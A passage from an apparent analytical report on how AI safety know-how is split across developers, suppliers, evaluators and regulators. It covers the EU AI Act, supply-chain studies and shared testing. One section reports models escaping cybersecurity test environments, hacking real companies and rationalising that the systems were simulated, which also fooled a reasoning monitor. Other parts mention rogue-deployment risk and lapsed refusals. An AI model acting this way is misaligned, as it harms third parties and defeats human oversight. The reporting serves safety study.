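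Their example is a company's mental health chatbot. When an employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, the system looks up their recent messages, which mention deadlines and late nights. Another firm's classifier labels this a crisis, the company's server adds a crisis plan, and an open-weight model writes a reply that follows it. The employee was only having a stressful moment but now has a formal report on file. A test of the language model might find nothing wrong, because the model followed the plan.

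Access to the model's parameters would not reveal this fault, because it lies in the system around the model. AI agents make testing harder still, because they can choose tools and other services while they work. The chain of components may then differ from one request to the next, so nobody can test in advance the exact chain a user will get.

The chatbot case is invented, and Neumann and Singh do not measure how often such interactions cause harm. The trouble with Claude Code in 2026 was real but simpler. Changes to the product made it worse, and the models were not at fault. Neumann and Singh want tests of whole systems to complement tests of models, not replace them. This seems right, because a filter can hide a dangerous tendency that a laboratory needs to know about. But somebody has to be able to assemble the whole system for testing, and in the hospital's case that is the software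 company, which may be the smallest firm involved.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, look at the same gap from the position of a regulated firm, such as a bank, that uses an AI agent. The bank knows best how it will use the agent, while the developer knows the model's limitations and known failure modes. The paper gives three reasons why the bank may not know of a risk that its suppliers have created:

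- A supplier knows about the risk but does not pass the knowledge on, most likely because it is commercially confidential.
- The supplier does not know that it has created a risk, since many AI errors are hard to foresee.
- The risk comes from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, and may not appear until the bank uses the system.

Contracts or reporting laws could help with confidentiality, but they cannot make a supplier disclose what it has not discovered. When a risk arises from an interaction, the bank's staff may be the first people able to observe it, so the suppliers depend on the bank's reports as much as the bank depends on their warnings.

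Reed and colleagues base these reasons on legal scholarship and do not estimate how common each one is. Microsoft funded the research, but the paper argues for regulating more of the supply chain, which would not obviously benefit a large supplier.

### Security tests that reached real companies

In 2026, knowledge about a failure was divided even among firms with plenty of money and expertise. Before releasing a model, laboratories test how well it could carry out a cyberattack, and outside companies build some of these tests. One is Irregular, a start-up with offices in Israel and the United States, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). It creates imitation company networks in which a model has to find hidden information. During such tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta reached the internet and broke into the systems of real organisations.

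Irregular built the environment, and Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew of the faulty configuration. In one test, Irregular had also invented a company name that happened to match a real web address. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says its initial check missed the match.

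If the engineers had talked to each other, they might have discovered the misunderstanding, which would make this a case of fragmentation. But if neither side knew that the connection was open, someone also needed to test it, and each company could easily have assumed that the other had.

#### Who noticed

Apparently nobody noticed Anthropic's incidents for months. The earliest dates from January 2026, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected anything. Irregular explains that models left the simulation in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced runs, usually after hundreds of steps. It typically had two or three days to complete thousands of runs, and its monitoring software flagged much of the activity anyway, because the models were supposed to behave like attackers.

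On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. The disclosure gave Anthropic its first reason to search records it already held. Two days later it began searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents.

That search missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, many of them from testing and training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. The review found no other cases of similar severity. A laboratory could not search customers' conversations this way if the customers used its model through a cloud platform that keeps those conversations private.

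The UK government's AI Security Institute noticed a separate problem much sooner. It had deliberately given models internet access for a test that began on 25 July, but some went beyond what it had authorised. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute was also an outside tester, so the boundary between organisations did not by itself prevent detection, and network monitoring probably mattered more.

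#### How the other laboratories learned

Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July. Two days later Irregular notified OpenAI of an incident involving OpenAI's models and mentioned related incidents at other laboratories. Google learned at the end of July that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May. It felt it did not have to make this public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

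So once one firm had found the problem, the news travelled quickly to others that shared its supplier, but more slowly to everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own accounts, but Meta confirmed its incident after a press report (Fortune, 2026), and Google did the same in September (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Irregular says it timed its account to follow its customers' statements. That is understandable for a contractor, but a laboratory that used another tester had to learn of the problem from public announcements or the press.

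#### What had gone wrong

The companies' explanations differed slightly. Irregular thought the test with the coincidental name revealed nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour. In July, Anthropic also regarded its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in Claude, which had apparently believed that everything was simulated.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers had restarted the recorded runs from various points and altered the evidence given to the model. Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried them most, usually carried on even when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared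 with about 30% for two newer models.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. Anthropic agrees that isolating the environments would have prevented the incidents, but its findings show that the model's behaviour was also at fault. Irregular was well placed to find the error in the set-up, but finding the fault in the model took experiments on the model, including on its internal activity, which an outside firm could run only with access from Anthropic.

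The same investigation supports Neumann and Singh's argument for testing components together. The models had run without the security filters that Anthropic builds into its products, and the company found that the filters on a later model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents. But a new monitoring system, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this reasoning. Testing the monitor on a model that reasoned more honestly would not have revealed the weakness.

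### What outside evaluators learn

Anthropic might have seen four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company as a quirk of that model. Irregular, which tests models for several laboratories, could see that other developers' models had made the same mistake in the same scenario, which no single laboratory could have known alone. But Irregular made the connection only after a customer had found the first cases.

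METR compares laboratories more deliberately. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the organisation access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to unpublished information about how the companies used and monitored AI. These companies compete, and probably none has seen so much of the others' work. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) summarises one of the risk report's conclusions, that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without humans knowing.

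METR has since studied failures as well as risks. In August it published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for which it spent six unpaid days at OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. In September Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators, so the investigators can ask about habits and doubts that nobody wrote down.

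Probably no single laboratory has this know-how. METR may have to keep OpenAI's secrets while it works at Anthropic, but its staff will remember which questions mattered. It is less clear how much of this knowledge returns to the laboratories. METR wrote a private report for each participant in the risk assessment, and the companies could approve the use of non-public evidence, as backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* explains. Those terms make companies more willing to take part, but they may keep some of the most useful comparisons unpublished.

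The evaluators depend on the firms they examine. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it model access and tokens for its research, and a laboratory that disliked the results could offer less next time. Relying on a few evaluators also spreads their mistakes, because several laboratories may use the same faulty test, as they did with Irregular's.

Evaluators of this kind also work mainly with the laboratories. They see how models behave in tests and inside the companies that build them, but not normally the hospital's instructions, its supplier's fine-tuning data or a 50-minute consultation. Even an evaluator with access to four laboratories would hear about the missing dose only if somebody at the hospital or software company reported it.

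## How much safety know-how can be written down and passed on

The company that makes the hospital's software can ask the laboratory how the model behaves with long consultations, instead of waiting for doctors to complain about missing doses. European Union law entitles the company to part of the answer.

### What the EU makes developers disclose

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the provider of a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, to give documentation to firms that build the model into their own systems. The documentation should help these firms understand what the model can and cannot do. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its architecture and size, the longest input it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data.

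A separate annex lists what the provider must prepare for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. For the most powerful models, the list includes evaluation results and an account of how the provider tried to make the model misbehave. These items are much closer to safety know-how, but they are not on the list for customers, and providers may protect their trade secrets. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from both lists unless the model is among the most powerful.

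The hospital's supplier would therefore learn the maximum input length, which is enough to check whether a host is cutting off the end of a consultation. If the laboratory's engineers have seen the model drop numbers from long texts, the supplier will hear about it only if the laboratory decides to describe it as a limitation.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It has also opened a channel for downstream firms to complain about a provider's documentation, 高雅 (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for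 information* reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August. It is too early to tell whether any of this has improved the documents.

#### When an adapter becomes a provider

A firm that changes a model enough takes on a provider's duties itself, though only for its own changes. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model. If Cursor's own training really accounted for 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5, Cursor used more than five times as much as Moonshot used to train the original model, which is far above the threshold.

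Guo and colleagues removed most of one model's refusals by training it on a hundred harmless examples, which would use a tiny fraction of that computing. A small firm can therefore seriously damage a model's safety training without having to document anything as a provider. The Commission had practical reasons for its choice, since computing is easy to measure and a stricter rule would burden thousands of firms. But computing is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed.

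#### Incident reports

Providers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act's definition covers deaths, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, but not a missing dose that the doctor types back in.

A second reporting duty covers high-risk systems, such as some medical devices, but the EU has postponed the rules it depends on. 高雅 reports that these rules now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The same revision simplifies smaller organisations' obligations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. This saves them money, but many of the firms that fine-tune and deploy models are small, so regulators may hear less from the companies that see many of the failures.

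Reports under either duty go to authorities, so another hospital's supplier benefits only if the authority passes on a warning. Authorities have sometimes learned of incidents late. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

#### What developers publish

Outside the EU, customers mostly depend on what developers choose to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored companies out of 100 on how much they disclosed about their main models. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, though part of the fall came from new questions and newly included companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing, and the use and effects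 of their models.

These scores measure disclosure, and a company could score well without revealing which of its safety tests its engineers distrust. Still, the gap on use and effects is a bad sign for customers, because that is where a developer would report failures it learned of from other customers.

### Explanations that get worse along the chain

Information can also deteriorate when each firm has to rework it before passing it on. Hopkins and colleagues studied this with the example of a hiring tool that relies on other companies' software to process CVs and recommendation letters. The tool's maker must explain to applicants why the tool rejected them.

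An explanation here is a set of numbers that measure how much a small change in each fact about the applicant would change the result. The toolmaker can calculate these numbers for its own model. To do the same for its suppliers' models, it would have to query each one hundreds or thousands of times, which would be very expensive. So it multiplies the explanations its suppliers provide by its own.

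Suppose an extra year of experience adds 0.2 points to a supplier's score, and each of those points adds 3 to the tool's rating. The true effect of the extra year is 0.6. If the supplier estimates its part at 0.25 and the toolmaker estimates its own at 3.6, the applicant will hear 0.9. The two firms were wrong by 25% and 20%, and the combined explanation is wrong by 50%. (These numbers are invented.)

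Hopkins and colleagues proved that the error in such an explanation can grow exponentially with the number of firms in the chain, assuming each firm's errors are random and independent of what happened upstream. They also simulated chains of different lengths and widths, using small neural networks trained on artificial data. For 100 cases in each of 50 runs, they compared the explanation assembled along the chain with one calculated with access to every model. As chains became longer or wider, the two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions. An applicant who followed the assembled explanation would also have had to change more about themselves to get a different decision.

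Lawmakers who require explanations would therefore have to limit the length of the chain or demand more accuracy from upstream firms as it grows. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that other kinds of information may have similar problems, but their evidence covers only explanations. A model's maximum input length is the same after five handovers as after one, but a safety score is more like the explanations in the experiment, because each firm that fine-tunes the model or adds a filter has to work out what the score now means.

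### Rules that let the developer do less

A law can also change how much safety know-how there is to pass on. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built an economic model of a developer that makes a general-purpose AI and a downstream firm that adapts it. The developer brings the product to safety level β₀, and the downstream firm then raises it to β₁. In the simplest version, customers pay for safety and the firms share the revenue:

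Developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Downstream firm's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the firms' costs. Costs rise with the square of the effort, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

In an invented example with r = 2, δ = ½ and both costs equal to 1, each firm earns 1 for every unit of safety in the final product, whichever firm added it. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.5 units, because any more would cost it more than it earned.

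Suppose a regulator requires the downstream firm to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.9. If the developer does nothing, the downstream firm must supply all 0.9 itself. It still makes a small profit, so it stays in the market. The developer saves its entire cost and earns more than before, but the product is less safe than it was without the rule.

| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
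|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the downstream firm | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 for the developer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 for the developer, 1.2 for the downstream firm | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With suitable duties on both firms, the product is safer and both firms earn more than without regulation. Without these duties, each firm does too little to improve the product because it gets only half of the revenue from its own improvements. The duties commit both firms to do more, and each profits from the other's effort.

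The example keeps the revenue shares fixed, whereas in the paper the firms bargain over them once they know the rule. Laufer and colleagues found that weak rules for downstream firms backfire in a wide range of settings, provided that without the rule the developer would have invested something in safety and the downstream firm would have made a profit. A rule is weak if it sets a minimum no higher than the safety level the firms would have reached without it. A stricter rule for the downstream firm alone can raise safety. In the example, a minimum of 1.2 would do so, but the developer would contribute just enough to keep the downstream firm in business, leaving it no profit.

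In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the problem to food inspection. If restaurants must inspect every ingredient and large suppliers have no duties, the suppliers can relax their own controls. Laufer adds that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

It also assumes that the downstream firm can tell how safe the developer's model is and can make up any shortfall at a known cost. A firm that cannot judge the model may wrongly think it has met the standard, and firms may be unable to repair some faults from pretraining. However, a developer with thousands of customers in many countries has a reputation to protect, so it would be unlikely to stop all safety work because of one rule for hospital software.

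The EU placed duties on both sides, which is roughly the policy the model supports. But because it postponed the high-risk rules, its enforceable safety duties fall mainly on developers. That is closer to the third row of the table than to the second, so the backfiring effect is not an immediate worry there. It would be in a country that regulated only the uses of AI. A developer that cut its safety work in response would also see fewer failures during testing and begin to lose its know-how.

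### People who change employers

A new colleague can answer questions about things that a document's writer didn't think worth including. Job changes are also the main way know-how moves between companies, according to Pisano and Shih's evidence.

AI laboratories have exchanged know-how through employees who change jobs from early on. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI systems, joined Anthropic in 2024. Departing employees remember which approaches wasted time, even when confidentiality agreements stop them from taking documents.

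When people change jobs, they probably spread practical safety knowledge much better among laboratories than between the layers of production. An engineer who is good at spotting a bad training run is worth most to a company that trains large models, and a firm that makes hospital software could rarely match the salary. The few who move downstream may be the only people at their new company who know what to ask the laboratory.

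When an employee leaves, the old employer loses their know-how unless coworkers have already picked it up. In chip design, coworkers have usually absorbed at least parts of it through code reviews, mentoring and debugging sessions, according to Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Academia x Industry*. Knowledge that belongs to a whole team, such as the sense of when to stop a training run, is harder for one person to take to a new employer.

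### Shared bodies and shared tests

Companies can also share know-how without staff changing jobs. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This should help when several laboratories have the same problem, as they did with Irregular's tests. The hospital's software supplier is not a member, and neither are most companies that fine-tune models.

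Sharing safety tests is another way for a company to pass on what it has learned, since a good test draws on experience of what goes wrong. In 2025, Anthropic published findings from a pilot exercise in which it and OpenAI evaluated each other's models. Anthropic has also released Petri, a tool in which AI agents create situations that may make another model misbehave. A firm that fine-tunes a model can run Petri on it without knowing how Anthropic's researchers chose the tool's methods, but the firm will then find it harder to tell when Petri has missed something.

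A specialist who runs the same test on several models can notice changes that the developer has overlooked. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received early access to OpenAI's model on 26 October. In one test, it asked the model for help in evading biological screening. With the outer safety filters switched off, the model rarely refused, although earlier models had. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and had updated versions from OpenAI a week later. One of these refused every request in the test, still without the outer filters. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout.

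This took about a week because SecureBio could give OpenAI a precise result to check, without anyone having to explain why the refusals had disappeared. OpenAI could change the model itself, which a hospital's supplier with the same finding could not do, and SecureBio could directly contact the people responsible.

### Letting AI write the manual

Experts often cannot explain how they do their work, but their decisions leave records. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could turn such records into useful instructions. They studied the teaching of arithmetic to young children.

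An earlier team interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to a pupil's mistake and condensed the answers into three steps. Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o 320 short conversations in which a pupil made a mistake, each with a novice's reply and an expert's. They asked the model to infer and write down the experts' reasoning. Then they recruited people who had never tutored maths, gave each person one version of the guidance or none, and asked them to reply to pupils' mistakes. The table shows how far their replies fell short of the experts' on a scale from 0 to 10, based on the answers of 456 people.

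| Guidance given to the novices | Average gap to the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's, without the conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from the conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| The experts' own account | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, from the conversations, at any length | −0.09 |

Only the last version did significantly better than the experts' own account. That improvement required both the records of what experts had done and no limit on the number of steps the model could use.

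The improvement was mostly in tone, however. GPT-4o's guidance included instructions to acknowledge the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, which the experts had listed only among many options. Novices who followed it wrote more caring replies than those who followed the experts' account, but not significantly more useful ones. GPT-4o also scored the replies, although Cho and colleagues got similar results with other models and compared its ratings with those of human tutors.

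For safety know-how, the equivalent records would be old alerts, incident reports and decisions to stop a training run, together with what the engineers did next. Large developers and cloud operators have many of these, and an AI system could probably extract rules from them that nobody had stated. It would have fewer examples of rare failures. Everyday arithmetic mistakes supplied 320 examples, but ByteDance's detector found only 18 incidents of silent data corruption. These rules would also be based on what engineers did, including their mistakes.

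#### Knowledge that travels inside a model

Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2026) argue in *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* that a trained model contains its own tacit knowledge, which one company can copy to another without anyone putting it into words. Chatterji is OpenAI's chief economist, but the company did not support the paper.

The main example is NotCo, a company that makes plant-based food using an AI system called Giuseppe. An early recipe for milk included dill, which turned the milk green, because nobody had specified that milk should be white. NotCo's chefs and food scientists kept making and tasting the recipes, and fed their judgements back into the system. NotCo now offers Giuseppe to other food companies, which benefit from those corrections without hiring the chefs.

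A company that downloads or rents a language model likewise receives a system made safer by its developer's work, but doesn't learn how that system fails. NotCo's customers do not learn which of Giuseppe's early recipes went wrong, and Cursor did not learn from Kimi's parameters what had gone wrong in Kimi's training. The food companies have chefs who would notice green milk immediately, whereas a company using a language model cannot see that a refusal has weakened until someone makes a request the model should refuse.

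### Safety work that AI can do, and judgement it may lack

AI agents can also do some safety research and record it more fully than people usually do. Chen and colleagues used agents to reduce ten known failures in small models. Each agent had to write a short paper about its method before training began, and the system then froze the paper so the agent could not adjust its reasoning to fit the result. A monitor compared each paper with the code and rejected any paper that left out something a reader would need to repeat the work. The agents posted their results on a shared forum. They started every attempt in a fresh session with only a file of notes on what they had tried, so they lost anything they had learned but not written down.

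Anthropic has released the software for running these agents, so other companies can use it on their own models. The agents outperformed 28 human researchers, but the comparison favored the agents. The researchers proposed ideas for only seven of the ten failures and could not revise them after seeing a result, whereas the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic also did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a company like Cursor would carry out.

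Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents look for methods that improve the scores, and people refine the results. Choosing what to test requires much more judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tried to measure a related skill, the ability to tell a promising safety project from a poor one. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them. The reviewers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

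The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the experts in 60% of them, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would do so in 77%. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even 60% could be close to guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models in general tests of AI agents. The small number of pairs makes the models hard to rank, but doing well at other work does not seem to guarantee good judgement of research.

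A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. When two proposals answered the same research question, the models also seemed to focus too much on how well each one answered it, which may be a weakness that better instructions could correct. On 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

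Models also fell short when tested on the ideas they propose. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write over 90,000 proposals from literature that ended in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the research but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Agreement with published work is a debatable standard, since researchers may overlook good ideas.

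In TASTE, researchers' preferences before discussion matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only cases in which researchers felt confident. The 77% figure applies only to pairs whose scores were far apart. Researchers were always compared with people from a different discussion, so the increase was not simply the result of partners persuading each other. Some of the early disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal, and others were real differences over which techniques would work. A company that asked one of these experts to write down their judgement before the discussion would have recorded something that the next expert might well reject.

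### Know-how that nobody recorded

AI may remove some of the occasions on which people used to pass on know-how. Lee and colleagues, who work at Meta and two American universities, describe this as a danger for chip design. Engineers know many things they haven't written down, such as why a design makes an exception to a timing rule or how to work around a power problem in one generation of chips. This did little harm while the same engineers did the designing. An AI agent that takes over the work has no access to this knowledge, so it may violate an unstated assumption.

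In the past, when an engineer left, their know-how faded gradually because colleagues had picked up parts of it by working with them. Lee and colleagues argue that once AI does the work, the loss becomes "binary", and that later, better models cannot recover what nobody recorded. If a company disappeared, its industry could permanently lose that company's unwritten knowledge. They recommend that firms record their constraints, assumptions and acceptance criteria in standard machine-readable formats, much as process design kits already do for some of this knowledge.

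This is a forecast by experienced practitioners, who offer no measurements to support it. "Binary" is probably too strong, since a firm can relearn a forgotten lesson by repeating the mistake. Relearning is very expensive in chips because nobody can patch a flaw in finished silicon. It is cheaper for language models because a developer can retrain them, but users face the failures until then.

The remedy Lee and colleagues propose would work well for knowledge that people could write down but have not, but it can do little for skills that engineers cannot describe. They recognise this limit when they discuss training. They think nobody can judge a design produced by an AI agent without having struggled with such decisions first-hand, so they want engineers to have worked through timing, power and verification problems themselves at least once. They also report that some engineers already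 let AI produce both a design and its tests, which breaks an old rule of keeping the two separate. If the agent has misunderstood the requirements, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding, and only somebody who knows the work will notice.
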